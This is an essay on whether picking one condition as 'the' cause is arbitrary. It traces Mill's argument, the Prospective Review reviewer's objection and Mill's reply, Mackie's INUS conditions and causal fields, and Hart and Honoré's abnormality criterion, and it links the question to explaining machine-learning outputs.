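# Is it arbitrary to pick one cause as the explanation? Mill's argument, its critics, and explanations of machine-learning predictions

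## One effect with many causes

Causal selection is the practice of naming one or a few of the conditions behind an event as its cause and treating the rest as background. Fire investigators do this when they attribute a house fire to a short circuit and leave out the oxygen, though the house could not have burned without it. In the 1840s the philosopher John Stuart Mill concluded that the choice has no scientific basis. Many philosophers agree with him, while others hold that some choices of cause are better than others but disagree about why. The problem has since arisen in computer science. Machine-learning models take in many features, as Tim Miller points out in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), so anyone who explains an output has to choose which features to mention.

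Miller's survey quotes an example from the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson about a death on the road. A physician might give the cause as "multiple haemorrhage", a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. "None is more true than any of the others," Hanson writes, although the context of the question makes some of them more relevant.

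Suppose that all four have their facts right. The driver took the corner carelessly, the shrubs hid what lay beyond it, the brakes could not stop the car in time, and the victim bled to death. The bleeding is a later stage of a process that the other three conditions started, so the physician and the barrister differ mainly over how far back to look. The barrister, the carriage-builder and the planner differ over which of several joint conditions to mention.

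Three questions are easy to confuse: which conditions made a difference to the death, which of those an explanation should mention, and whether the resulting statement is accurate. The colour of the car made no difference, and neither did a worn brake block if the driver never touched the pedal. If the brakes did make a difference, a mechanic who says they were the only thing that mattered may have named the condition the customer wanted to hear about, but the statement is still false because other conditions mattered too.

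### Relevance, selection and explanation

A condition is causally relevant to an effect if changing it, with the rest suitably held fixed, would change the effect. James Woodward uses roughly this notion in *What Explains Causal Selection?*. By this test, even ordinary events have a great many relevant conditions. In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis lists causes of a car crash, including ice on the road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car, and says there are more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, police officers explaining an accident mention two things, drink and ice.

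Explanations in biology leave out even more causes. Bas van Fraassen's example in *The Scientific Image* (1980) is the extinction of the Irish elk. A small difference in the animal's speed, height, hoof contact area, food supply or migration habits might have decided whether the species survived. People usually explain the extinction by the antlers alone, which sexual selection had made huge and cumbersome. Van Fraassen stresses that the other factors also contributed.

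On the usual view, relevance does not depend on who is asking. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock represent causal structure by a set of equations that state how each variable depends on others. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), they write that these equations describe objective features of the world and do not depend on what is salient in a conversation. They also describe the mistake, which the usual view warns against, of inferring that something is not a cause because it would be odd to mention it. However, they think that the considerations that guide selection also help to settle which conditions count as actual causes of a particular event.

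People select causes from conditions they already consider relevant. In Woodward's description, the speaker calls one or some of these conditions "the" cause or "a" cause and withholds that status from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* gives an example with several selected causes. When four movers carry a piano upstairs, it would be natural to name the efforts of all four as causes and leave the staircase in the background. On this account, the word "the" adds little, because "the cause" refers to the most salient cause in a context, much as "the dog" refers to the most salient dog, and nobody infers from "the dog" that there are no others.

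People may also leave a condition out of an explanation for different reasons, which Miller, following the psychologist Denis Hilton, calls discounting and backgrounding. Investigators discount a possible cause when new information about a rival makes it less likely that the first one was at work. They background a cause when it did contribute but does not help answer the question, perhaps because the listener already knows about it. The carriage-builder's explanation is wrong if the records show that the driver never braked, but it can also be correct and add nothing new, as when everyone has already read the report on the brakes.

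Miller defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. According to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, whose analysis both Miller and van Fraassen use, a why-question consists of the word "why" and a statement that the asker takes to be true. Someone who asks "Why did the conductor warp during the short circuit?" assumes that it warped then. If it had warped earlier, the right response would be to correct the asker, since there would be nothing to explain. Many why-questions also include an unspoken "rather than what?", which affects which answers are adequate.

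Asking for a scientific explanation does not remove the choice among causes. Van Fraassen observes that Hanson's physician and a motor mechanic may both answer scientifically, the physician by explaining the death of a human organism and the mechanic by explaining a fatal car crash. They draw on different sciences, and each can rely on good theory and careful tests.

### How two true explanations can name different causes

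The planner is in effect claiming that if the shrubs had been gone and the brakes just as bad, the driver would have seen the danger sooner and nobody would have died. The carriage-builder is claiming that nobody would have died if the brakes had been good and the shrubs still there. Both claims can be true of the same accident, just as either pulling the plug or unscrewing the bulb would turn off a lamp.

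Van Fraassen thinks that in one sense the two answers still do not combine. The planner holds the car fixed and varies the surroundings, while the mechanic does the reverse, and nobody can do both at once. Choosing a cause is therefore "a matter of competing counterfactuals" (statements about what would have happened had things been different), unlike choosing a tourist attraction, where one simply points to whatever is most interesting. But the competition is over which supposition to pursue, so both statements remain true and a speaker can make them one after the other.

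Adding up the contributions is harder. If the careless driving, the bad brakes and the shrubs were each needed for the death, then correcting any one of them would have prevented it. Each accounts for the whole difference between a death and no death, so we can't assign them percentages without a further rule for dividing the credit.

The explanations would contradict each other only if somebody claimed more, for example if the carriage-builder's lawyer argued that the car would have hit the victim even with perfect brakes. That dispute would be about whether the brakes were relevant, and skid marks could settle it.

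### Conjunctive and disjunctive structures

Causes do not always depend on one another in this way. In one of Woodward's examples, a fire needs both a lit match and dry leaves, which makes the structure conjunctive. (Older discussions use oxygen instead of dry leaves. Woodward avoids oxygen because the psychologists Patricia Cheng and Laura Novick found in 1991 that people do not count a factor as a cause if it is always present.) The structure is disjunctive in another of his examples, where either of two diseases is enough to kill.

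| First cause | Second cause | Effect that needs both (conjunctive) | Effect that needs only one (disjunctive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | occurs | occurs |
| present | absent | does not occur | occurs |
| absent | present | does not occur | occurs |
| absent | absent | does not occur | does not occur |

The question of selection arises in the first row, where both causes and the effect are present. In the conjunctive case, relevance is simple to check, because removing either the match or the leaves prevents the fire.

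The same check gives a strange result for the two diseases. If either one is removed, the patient still dies of the other. So if a cause had to be something without which the effect would not have happened, neither disease would be a cause, and the death would be left without one. This is why the definition of causal relevance requires the rest to be *suitably* held fixed. To test one disease, we have to suppose the other absent, and then the patient dies with the disease and lives without it.

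A disjunctive structure differs from a case in which one cause produces the effect before another can. In a stock example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would otherwise have broken the bottle, but Woodward treats it as causally irrelevant to the breaking. Naming Suzy's throw as the cause therefore involves no selection, because it was the only candidate. The case of the two diseases differs from this one only if both were really at work in the patient, which is a medical question.

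The structure can also change with the question. If the question is why a fire broke out, the structure is conjunctive, because the fire needs both the match and the leaves. But the absence of either is enough to prevent a fire, so the same factors may form a disjunctive structure when the question is why there was no fire.

Some writers think that how the causes combine should affect which one to mention. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes a house fire with two causes, one rarer than the other, and a speaker who does not know what the listener plans to do with the answer. It recommends citing the rarer cause if the fire needed both and the more common one if either was enough, even though the causes and their frequencies are the same in both cases. It argues that this choice is more useful to someone who may want to start or prevent such fires.

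### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

Calling a choice of cause arbitrary may mean that it is unsystematic, that it depends on a purpose or an audience, that convention determines it, or that it has no basis in the facts. A choice can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not the others.

A choice is unsystematic if it follows no pattern. Woodward reports a 2020 experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard in which people watched animations of two balls heading for a third, which would go through a gate only if both struck it. In one version, barriers stopped both balls, and the viewers had to say which stoppage better explained why the third ball had not gone through. One ball was usually stopped and the other usually got past, but the viewers split evenly between the two.

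A choice fixed by convention follows a shared rule that could have been different. Van Fraassen mentions the commitment not to call anything cream unless it came from a cow, which he thought was falling into disuse. Similarly, one death registry might have its clerks record the last disease in the chain as the cause of death, while another has them record the first. Both rules would produce consistent records, but under either one it would be a mistake to record a disease the patient never had.

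Suppose an official always names whichever relevant condition comes first in the alphabet. For Hanson's accident, the official will say "brakes", because it comes before "driving" and "shrubbery". Anyone can predict this answer, but no convention requires it and it serves no purpose. The choice also has no ground in the facts, since nothing about the accident favours the brakes over the other two conditions. Yet it is true that the brakes caused the death. Showing that a causal statement is accurate therefore does not show that there was any reason to choose it.

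Other choices depend on a purpose or an audience. *The Metaphysics of Causation* points out that a speaker's selections may seem capricious to someone who does not know what the speaker is trying to find out, but become predictable once that is known. The planner names the shrubbery because their job is to make the turning safer, and a different planner with the same job would probably name it too.

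An answer that is relative in this way can still be wrong. Which hospital is nearest depends on where a person is standing, but that person does not get to decide which one it is. If the shrubs were only knee-high, the planner's answer is wrong, because cutting them back would have saved nobody. If the planner answers "multiple haemorrhage", the answer is true, but the town still does not know what to do about the turning. Woodward does not think dependence on interests threatens objectivity, because once someone has specified the goal or the causal question, whether an answer is correct is often an objective matter.

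## Mill's argument that the choice of a cause is capricious

In *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive*, Mill wanted to explain how people discover laws of nature from experience. He needed a definition of cause for this and wanted one that went no further than observation, so he left aside whether causes have some hidden power to bring about their effects. He defined the cause of an event as whatever the event invariably follows. His argument about selecting one cause relies on this definition and comes just after it, in the chapter *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*.

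### The whole set of conditions

Suppose a man eats a certain dish and dies, and he would have lived if he hadn't eaten it. People will say that eating the dish caused his death. But death need not invariably follow eating the dish, since other people may eat it unharmed. Mill argues that death invariably follows some combination of circumstances, perhaps eating the dish together with the man's constitution, his health that day and even the state of the atmosphere. He calls this whole combination "the real Cause" and thinks we have no right to give that name to one of its members and withhold it from the others.

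The complete cause includes negative conditions as well as positive ones. If an antidote would have saved the man, its absence is part of the cause. Listing every such absence would be tedious, so Mill groups them under one heading, the absence of counteracting causes.

In another of Mill's examples, a man takes mercury, which was then a common medicine, goes outdoors and catches cold. People blame the outdoor air. But if he would have stayed well without the mercury, Mill says it is more accurate to say that he caught cold from going out while the mercury was acting on him.

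The argument has four steps:

1. An event invariably follows only the whole set of its conditions, positive and negative.
2. Each condition in the set was equally indispensable, so none has a closer relation to the event than the rest.
3. People may call almost any of the conditions the cause, depending on what they want to say at the time.
4. The distinction between the cause and the mere conditions therefore has no scientific ground.

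Mill thinks the best evidence for his conclusion is the "capricious manner" in which people choose a cause, and he devotes most of his examples to it.

### From the ladder to the sentinel

When a man's foot slips on a ladder and he falls to his death, nobody mentions his weight, although it was as necessary to the fall as the slip was. Mill explains that the speaker doesn't need to mention it because everyone knows that men have weight.

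In the case of a casting vote, the conditions are as alike as they could be. Suppose an assembly divides fifty to fifty and the chairman's vote carries the bill. People sometimes call the chairman the cause of everything the new law leads to. Yet if any one of the other fifty supporters had stayed at home, the bill would have lost by forty-nine to fifty, and the chairman would have had no tie to break. Mill says that nobody really believes the chairman's vote contributed more than any other vote in favour. People single it out to insist on the chairman's personal responsibility.

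In the cases of the dish, the ladder and the vote, people name the condition that came last. The same goes for the royal assent that turns a bill into law. The monarch gives it only when everything else is in place, though Mill remarks that no one any longer regards it as the main condition. Mill's next example, a stone that sinks when someone throws it into water, shows that "the cause" does not simply mean the last condition to arrive.

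| Condition | Do people call it the cause of the sinking? |
|---|---|
| There is a stone | No, because the question already mentions it |
| There is water | No, for the same reason |
| Someone has thrown the stone into the water | No, for the same reason |
| The earth exists | Yes, usually as "the earth's attraction" |
| The stone is close enough for the earth's attraction to outweigh that of any other body | Yes |
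| The stone weighs more than an equal volume of water | Yes |

Mill thinks any of the last three answers would pass as correct, and none of them mentions an event. The earth was there all along, and the stone was denser than water before anybody picked it up. The throwing is the only event in the list, and nobody names it as the cause.

People even call something that did not happen a cause. They say that the enemy surprised an army because the sentinel was off his post. Mill points out that the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. The statement means only that the enemy would not have surprised the army if the sentinel had been on duty.

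### Why people name the condition they do

According to Mill, the conditions are all on a par, but timing creates the illusion that eating the dish is more closely connected with a man's death than the other conditions are. The man's constitution and state of health were lasting states, which might have gone on for years without killing him. Once he ate, nothing more was needed and the effect began. Mill thinks the same illusion affects scientists. They are reluctant to say that the earth makes bodies fall, because the earth has existed for an indefinite time, so they speak of a force that the earth exerts, which they can imagine as a new event at every moment.

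When timing does not settle which condition people call the cause, they usually name either the one that is "superficially the most conspicuous" or the one they happen to be insisting on. The second motive is stronger, and Mill uses it to explain why people call the sentinel's absence the cause. An absence is hardly conspicuous, but someone who wants to stress that a guard was needed will still name it.

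Grammar also affects which condition we call the cause. People usually distinguish an agent, which acts, from a patient, which is acted upon, and call only the agent the cause. Mill thinks this distinction is merely verbal. If someone asks what makes a stone fall, the answer "the stone" sounds absurd because the questioner has already described the stone as the thing that falls. But according to the theory of gravitation, the stone attracts the earth just as the earth attracts the stone. Similarly, we call prussic acid the agent of a poisoning, though the victim's organs take as active a part in the death as the acid does. We also speak as if only the teacher acts in a lesson, though the pupil's existing knowledge helps or hinders it.

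### A reviewer's rival criterion

In 1850 a reviewer in the *Prospective Review* objected that people do follow a rule, applying the word "cause" to the condition that exercises force and would always tend to produce the same or a similar effect. The reviewer thought everyone would feel it was incorrect to call the sentinel's absence the cause of the surprise. Whatever lured him away could be the cause, in the reviewer's view, because it removed a power that would have resisted the enemy.

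In a later edition, Mill replied in a long footnote. If somebody bribed the sentinel to leave, he argued, the bribe's only direct effect was the sentinel's absence. The bribe can therefore have led to the surprise only through the absence, so it makes no sense to accept the bribe as a remote cause while denying that the absence was the nearer one.

Mill then gives cases in which people pass over the condition that exerts force. The man's weight brought him down from the ladder, but people name the slip. When someone stumbles on a frosty day, the only active force is the effort of walking, but we say that the ground was slippery or the walker was careless. Most people would say that the army of Xerxes defeated that of Leonidas because of its enormous numbers, and nobody would say it won because it fought. We also say that opening the flood-gates causes the water to flow, though the water supplies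 all the force and opening the gates only removes the barrier.

The reviewer's best example was a death by poison. The victim had to have bodily organs for the poison to work, but nobody would call them the cause of death. Mill agrees, and explains that the condition we name is always one that "the hearer may require to be informed of", whereas everyone already knows that people have bodies. He then imagines a case in which having a body would be worth mentioning. If Faust and Mephistopheles drank poison together, one might well say that Faust died because he was human and had a body, while Mephistopheles survived because he was a spirit.

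Mill treats the reviewer's other examples in the same way. Nobody says that a man wrote a book because he had time for it, since we take that for granted. But we may say that a man drowned because he could not swim, since "drowned" already implies that he was in the water. The reviewer also claimed that relations of space and time are never causes. Mill answers that a secret may get out because someone spoke of it where another person could hear, and that one tree may be taller than its neighbour because somebody planted it earlier.

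I think this refutes force as a criterion, at least as an account of how people talk. But the reviewer had also said that a cause tends at all times to produce its effect, and Mill does not reply to that. This part of the criterion fits the poison case rather well. Poison kills most people who swallow enough of it, whereas most people with bodily organs come to no harm on a given day, and this difference does not depend on what the hearer knows. (Later writers discuss a similar property under the name of stability.) It fits the ladder case less well, because weight tends at all times to bring people down, yet we don't name it as the cause. So this part doesn't always describe usage either, but it does identify a difference between conditions that Mill's list of motives leaves out.

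The footnote also makes the word "capricious" seem too strong. If speakers name the condition that their hearers need to know about, anyone who knows what the hearers know can often predict the choice. But if Mill is right, nobody can predict it from the facts about the fall or the poisoning alone.

### What Mill did not think was arbitrary

In a survey of research on explanation, Miller reports that Mill considered both causal connection and the selection of an explanation arbitrary. This is roughly right about selection but wrong about connection. For Mill, whether an event invariably follows a given set of conditions is a matter of fact. We may not have discovered the conditions that an event invariably follows, but he says we never doubt that they exist.

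Mill also argues that invariable succession is not enough for causation. The philosopher Thomas Reid had objected that if it were, night would be the cause of day, since day has always followed it. Mill answers that the effect must follow *unconditionally*, whatever else we suppose. Day follows night only if the sun rises. If the sun stayed above the horizon, it would always be day, without any night before it, and if the sun never rose again, the night might last for ever. We learn this from experience, he says, because we see twice every twenty-four hours that daylight comes and goes with the sun.

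Miller uses "causal connection" for the mental process of identifying causes, so he may have meant that people identify causes arbitrarily. Mill did not think that either. Later in *A System of Logic*, Mill describes his Method of Difference. Suppose that conditions A, B and C together produce effects a, b and c, and that B and C without A produce only b and c. Then in this instance A was either the cause of a or an indispensable part of its cause. Miller describes the method as a use of statistical correlations, but Mill says that one positive case and one negative case are enough. An investigator can use the method to establish that A was relevant, but not whether A deserves to be called *the* cause, which is the only thing Mill thought science could not decide.

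Mill appeals to convention in places, but his view of selection is not quite conventionalist. He allows that it may "consist with usage" to blame the man's cold on the air, and he asks which way of describing the fall from the ladder is more agreeable to custom. Custom settles what a speaker can say without sounding odd, but not which condition to name, and Mill expressly denies that people always keep to the rule of naming the last condition or to any other rule. A registry clerk told to record the last disease in a chain is following a convention, whereas Mill's speaker has no such instructions and has to consider what the hearer does not yet know, which no agreement among speakers could change.

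### More than one sufficient set

Mill says that every condition of the man's death was indispensable, but five chapters later he complicates this with what he calls the plurality of causes. Many different causes may produce death, and an effect that one cause did produce may be "perfectly capable of being produced without it". So eating the dish was indispensable to this death as things stood that day, but neither eating it nor the whole combination of conditions was indispensable to death in general.

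J. L. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, builds this complication into an analysis of what people mean when they name a cause. In his example, experts conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since somebody might have overturned a lighted oil stove instead. They also know that it was not sufficient, because the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. They mean that the short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire. Mackie calls such a part an INUS condition, after the initials of these four words.

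The definition is easier to use with symbols. Let A be the short circuit, X the other conditions that together with it were enough for the fire, and Y all the other combinations that would have been enough. Then there is a fire if and only if

(A and X) or Y.

A is an INUS condition if some formula of this kind is true and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Someone who says A caused this particular fire usually also claims that A and X were both present and that none of the alternative combinations in Y was present.

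This repairs the first step of Mill's argument, since an event now follows *a* sufficient set of conditions, and there may be several such sets. It also weakens his complaint about naming a single condition. Mill regards "the short circuit caused the fire" as an incomplete statement of the real cause, acceptable in conversation but improper in science. On Mackie's analysis, the sentence says that the short circuit and some other conditions, X, together formed a sufficient set. An investigator can know this is true even when nobody can list everything in X. If a chemist dips blue litmus paper into a liquid and it turns red, and nothing else that might matter has changed, the chemist has learned that the dipping turned it red, even without knowing the full law.

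Mackie's definition does not cover disjunctive cases, in which neither cause was indispensable. In one of his examples, a firing squad shoots a man and two bullets pass through his heart at the same moment. Mackie thinks the exclusion fits the way people talk, because they would hesitate to say of either bullet that it caused the death. Mill's claim that the conditions are equally indispensable also fails here, but the case still gives no reason to choose one cause over the other, since nothing distinguishes the two bullets.

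The idea of a sufficient set faces a harder problem. The short circuit and the other conditions guarantee a fire only if no nuclear explosion destroys the earth a moment later. If we keep adding such conditions, the complete cause grows to include the whole prior state of the universe. That state is unlikely ever to recur, so there is little use in saying that the effect invariably follows it. Mill can reply that his general heading, the absence of counteracting causes, already covers the explosion. But if anything that would have stopped the fire counts as a counteracting cause, we are saying only that the fire follows unless something stops it.

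Mackie's solution is that every causal question has a *causal field*, the range of cases within which the cause has to make the difference. If "What causes influenza?" is about human beings in general, the answer has to distinguish those who catch it from those who don't. If it is about people in places where the virus is already present, the virus cannot be the answer, because it is present throughout the field. For the house fire, the field is the history of that house, and an explosion that destroyed the earth would fall outside it. The conditions therefore need to be sufficient only within the field.

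The same event can have different causes relative to different fields. Suppose a man who has been exposed to radiation develops skin cancer. If the question is why he has it now but did not before, the field is his life and the radiation may be the cause. If the question is why he developed it but other men with the same exposure did not, the radiation is part of the field, and the cause may be something unidentified in his constitution.

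This does not overturn Mill's conclusion. Mackie says it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature of the house as a condition or as part of the field, although we cannot do both at once. Even after we fix the field, several conditions usually remain, and each "can equally be regarded as the cause". We may call some predisposing causes and others triggering causes, but Mackie thinks it is "quite arbitrary" to call one main and another secondary when both were necessary parts of the set.

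### Whether equally indispensable conditions are equal

Even if every condition in the set was indispensable, the conditions may still differ in other ways. The chairman voted last and knew that the vote was tied, which none of the other supporters could have known when they voted. Everybody who eats dinner has a constitution of some kind, but few people eat a dish that kills them. Mill needs a reason to think that these differences don't affect which condition is the cause.

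Mill defines causation as nothing more than invariable and unconditional sequence. On that definition, a condition can be related to the effect only by belonging to the set of conditions that the effect follows, and no condition belongs to that set more than another. The step from "equally indispensable" to "no closer relation" is therefore sound on his definition, but it fails if some conditions *produce* the effect, for example by passing energy to it, while others merely allow it to happen.

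Mill comes close to drawing this distinction. He says that the sentinel's absence was "no producing cause" and that nothing can follow from a mere negation. He also allows, as a convenience, that we may limit the word "cause" to the positive conditions and take the absence of counteracting causes for granted. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his answer to the reviewer, where he insists that the absence must be a cause if the bribe is one. Perhaps that answer concerns only ordinary speech, in which case there is no contradiction. But then Mill does recognise a difference among the conditions that doesn't depend on the speaker's purposes. That difference would not be enough to pick out one condition as the cause, since most events have several positive conditions.

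The transfer of energy does not identify a single cause either. Near the end of the chapter, Mill accepts it as one test for distinguishing causation from coincidence. If an effect consists in setting matter in motion, any object that lost motion in the process contributed to the effect. He thinks this is the true part of the claim that the cause is the condition that exerts force. But several objects may lose motion in the same collision, and the test shows only that each contributed.

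Being necessary for an effect does not seem to be enough for a condition to count as its cause. Mackie mentions that we call a certain virus *the* cause of yellow fever but say only that eating sweets *causes* dental decay. This usage seems to follow a real difference, since nobody gets yellow fever without the virus, whereas teeth can decay without sweets. One might therefore propose that the cause of a kind of event is the condition that every instance of it requires, which would not depend on anyone's interests. But the virus gives yellow fever only to people who lack immunity to it, so lack of immunity looks just as necessary as the virus, and nobody calls it the cause.

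Philosophers now use the term "egalitarian" for the view that all causally relevant conditions are equally causes, whichever of them we mention. Lewis defended a modern version of this view, and Bebb and Beebee (2024), in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, consider whether experiments on how people rate causes count against it. Mill agrees with egalitarians that no condition has a better claim than the rest to be called the cause, but his position is slightly different. Strictly speaking, he calls only the whole set of conditions the cause, whereas egalitarians call each condition a cause.

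### Whether a varying choice can have a ground

Mill's evidence from ordinary speech supports his conclusion less well than he suggests. English speakers used to call whales fish, but that had no bearing on whether whales and fish differ. Similarly, people might name causes haphazardly even if one condition did have a special relation to the effect. The examples of the ladder and the stone show that ordinary usage does not mark such a relation. To show that no such relation exists, Mill has to rely on his definition of cause.

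As with the nearest hospital, a choice of cause can vary with the speaker's purpose and still have a basis in the facts. Suppose the army's commander asks why the enemy surprised it, and wants to prevent this from happening again. A sentinel at his post would have raised the alarm, whereas the commander could not abolish the enemy and the soldiers had to sleep at some point. Given the commander's aim, these facts favour the sentinel's absence over the other conditions. The enemy's general, who wants to repeat the success, might do better to look at how quietly the attackers approached.

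Mill could accept all this. He says that people choose a cause according to the purpose of their discourse, but claims that the distinction has no *scientific* ground. He seems to mean that a law of nature connects the effect with the whole set of conditions and gives no special place to any of them. The example of the commander does not refute that claim. But the claim leaves open whether some purposes are so widely shared, or some differences among conditions so important to them, that nearly everyone would choose alike. One such difference might be that the sentinel had orders to be at his post, while nobody had ordered the soldiers to stay awake.

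## Abnormal events and deliberate acts as the causes that count

Philosophers after Mill looked for a test to pick out the cause in cases like the sentinel's. Some asked whether anyone could have controlled a condition, and others asked whether it was abnormal.

R. G. Collingwood, in *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (1938, reprinted 2014), distinguished three meanings of "cause". In the original meaning, one person causes another to act by giving them a motive. In the second, the cause of a natural event is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent that event. In the third, an effect follows its cause by a law of nature. Collingwood thought that only the original meaning was proper, and that people who have control in mind should speak of means and ends.

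The rule that the cause is the condition somebody can do something about fits some cases but not others. It explains why Hanson's planner names the shrubbery and his carriage-builder names the brakes. But people say that droughts cause famines, though nobody can prevent a drought. And firefighters can put out a fire by cutting off its oxygen, yet they don't say that the oxygen caused it.

### Common sense in court

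The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the lawyer Tony Honoré gave a fuller answer in *Causation in the Law* (1959, revised 1985). Before holding a defendant liable for a harm, English and American courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. They then ask whether something else, such as a third person's act, came between the conduct and the harm in a way that relieves the defendant of liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article of the same name describes a dispute over whether this second question is one of fact or policy.

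Judges often say they use common sense to decide which cause counts. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) quotes Lord Reid, who wrote in a 1953 case that any logical or scientific theory of causation was "quite irrelevant" to legal liability. Many legal scholars think such remarks hide the judges' real reasons. Hart and Honoré took the judges at their word and tried to state the principles that ordinary people follow. They concluded that common sense "is not a matter of inexplicable or arbitrary assertions", whereas Mill had concluded from the same sort of everyday examples that people's choice of a cause is merely capricious.

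### What turns a condition into a cause

Hart and Honoré begin with the conditions without which the effect would not have happened, leaving aside cases in which several causes were each sufficient. Their central idea is that a cause interferes with a course of events that would normally have taken place. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, reduces their account to three requirements. A condition is a cause, and not a "mere condition", if:

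1. it is either a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition;
2. if it is an abnormal condition, it is abnormal from the enquirer's point of view;
3. no later act or coincidence defeats its claim to be the cause.

A condition is abnormal if it is not part of the usual state or operation of the thing under enquiry. Houses always have oxygen in them, so when one burns down, the oxygen is a mere condition. A short circuit is abnormal and an arsonist's act is voluntary, so either can be the cause. A car whose brakes fail would not have crashed if its engine had been off, but cars on the road normally have their engines running, so the brake failure is the cause. An abnormal condition can also be a state such as ice on the road, a lack of rain, or an omission such as driving in the dark without lights.

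This account fits some of Mill's examples well. The man on the ladder always had weight, but his foot did not usually slip, and sentinels are normally at their posts. Mill thought people left out the man's weight because everyone knew about it. The two explanations often agree, because people usually know what is normal. But even if everyone at an inquest already knows that a car's brakes failed, the failure is still the cause of the crash, as Hart and Honoré's account implies.

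Voluntary acts can be causes even when they are normal, provided they are free, deliberate and informed. Dray (1986) points out in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* that people also tend to stop tracing causes back in time when they reach such an act. In his example, a man who knows a hurricane is coming deliberately weakens the bracing of his neighbour's roof. Just before the roof collapses, the wind and the weak bracing are enough to bring it down. But someone looking for the cause will look past the bracing to the man who weakened it, and will be reluctant to go back further, for instance to the quarrel that made him do it.

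### Normal here, and normal compared with what

The cause can change with the situation. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory whose staff take precautions to keep oxygen out, oxygen may well be the cause. Anyone can agree that oxygen is usual in houses and unusual in that laboratory. In a similar example from Dray, the hurricane is the cause of the damage where hurricanes are unheard of, but where they are common, people blame the residents for failing to prepare.

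In other examples the situation stays the same and only the person asking about the cause changes. Hart and Honoré describe one case of a famine in India and another of a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips.

| Effect | Enquirer | Compared with | Cause | Mere condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Indian peasant | Other years | Drought | Government's failure to store food |
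| Famine | World Food Authority | Other countries | Government's failure to store food | Drought |
| Indigestion | The man's wife | His other meals | Parsnips | Ulcer |
| Indigestion | Doctor | Other people | Ulcer | Parsnips |

The peasant and the Authority can agree about everything that happened. They differ only over what to treat as normal.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam took this kind of disagreement further in an example that Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, quotes. Some Venusians land on Earth and see a forest fire. One of them says it knows the cause: the planet's atmosphere "is saturated with oxygen". The local forest rangers would name the lightning that started the fire. In Bebb and Beebee's version, lightning is very common on Venus, so each group takes for granted what the other finds remarkable. (They regret that nobody can test this, for lack of suitable experimental subjects.)

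The Venusians' answer resembles the one about the laboratory, but the forest is on Earth, where oxygen is usual, and oxygen is abnormal there only in comparison with places like Venus. Bebb and Beebee observe that whether something is statistically abnormal generally depends on the reference class, the group of cases in which we count how often it occurs. Once we choose the class, the answer is a matter of fact, so a Venusian who said that oxygen was rare in Earth's forests would be wrong. But nothing about the fire determines whether we should compare it with other days in the same forest or with other planets.

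Hart and Honoré accept both the wife's answer and the doctor's, and the doctor's seems as good as hers. But if we always compared a thing with its own past, as the phrase "usual state" suggests, we could name the lightning, the drought and the parsnips as causes, but not an ulcer that the man has had for years. On their account, therefore, the facts justify selecting one cause only relative to a comparison that the enquirer supplies, much as they do on Mackie's account of the causal field.

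They also believe that the distinction between causes and mere conditions is part of the meaning of causal words. Schaffer counts them among the forerunners of his view that the same causal sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. On that view, a Venusian who says that oxygen caused the fire and a ranger who denies it may both be saying something true. Mill's followers can reply that both conditions were causes and that the ranger merely had no reason to mention the oxygen.

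### Values in the choice of a standard

Dray says that choosing a standard of comparison can involve value judgements. The peasant expects little of the government and so regards its failure to store food as normal. The Authority judges the government by what other governments do, or ought to do, where droughts are frequent. This morally more demanding standard affects which condition the Authority calls the cause.

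The historians A. J. P. Taylor and Hugh Trevor-Roper disagreed in a similar way about the cause of the Second World War. Taylor held that Hitler's policies before the war were aggressive but normal for a country that was potentially the greatest power in Europe. He thought the abnormal thing, and so the real cause, was that the other powers neither kept Germany weak nor helped it regain its natural position. Taylor judged by several centuries of great-power politics, while Trevor-Roper judged by a much shorter period in which he saw higher standards of international conduct. Trevor-Roper also objected that Hitler's policies were far more aggressive than those of his predecessors. Historians can check that claim against the documents, but they cannot use the documents to decide which period should be the standard.

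Judging whether an act was voluntary raises the same difficulty. An act is not fully voluntary if the person did it under threat or from a pressing obligation. Being threatened with a gun excuses an act more than being frowned at does, and Dray thinks the difference has a moral basis. His example is the Mexican War of 1846, which Norman Graebner blamed on American impatience for territory. Graebner argued that Mexico could only fight or capitulate, and that national honour made capitulation unthinkable, whereas the United States could have pressed harder, moderated its demands or let matters drift. A historian who gave less weight to national honour might say that Mexico had a choice too.

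As Lipton notes, Hart and Honoré allowed that the question of which conditions are causes and which are mere conditions is less factual than the question of whether the effect would have occurred without a given condition. But if Dray is right, some of their own examples depend on values more than they acknowledged.

### Later acts and coincidences

A voluntary act can be necessary for a harm without being its cause, because of what happens afterwards. In Hart and Honoré's best-known example, A throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to die out, B, who is not working with A, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. B's act, not A's, caused the forest fire, even if A had wanted to burn the forest. A coincidence can have the same effect. If A knocks B to the ground just as a falling tree kills B there, A has caused B's bruises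 but not his death.

A later event does not always stop an earlier act from counting as a cause. Someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York has helped to cause its loss, even though a thief then chose to take it. In Lipton's summary, a later voluntary act that exploits the situation stops the earlier act from counting as a cause unless people commonly exploit such opportunities. An abnormal event or an unlikely coincidence does the same unless the person who acted first foresaw it. If someone lights a fire knowing from a reliable forecast that a hurricane will arrive in an hour, lighting the fire is still a cause of the damage.

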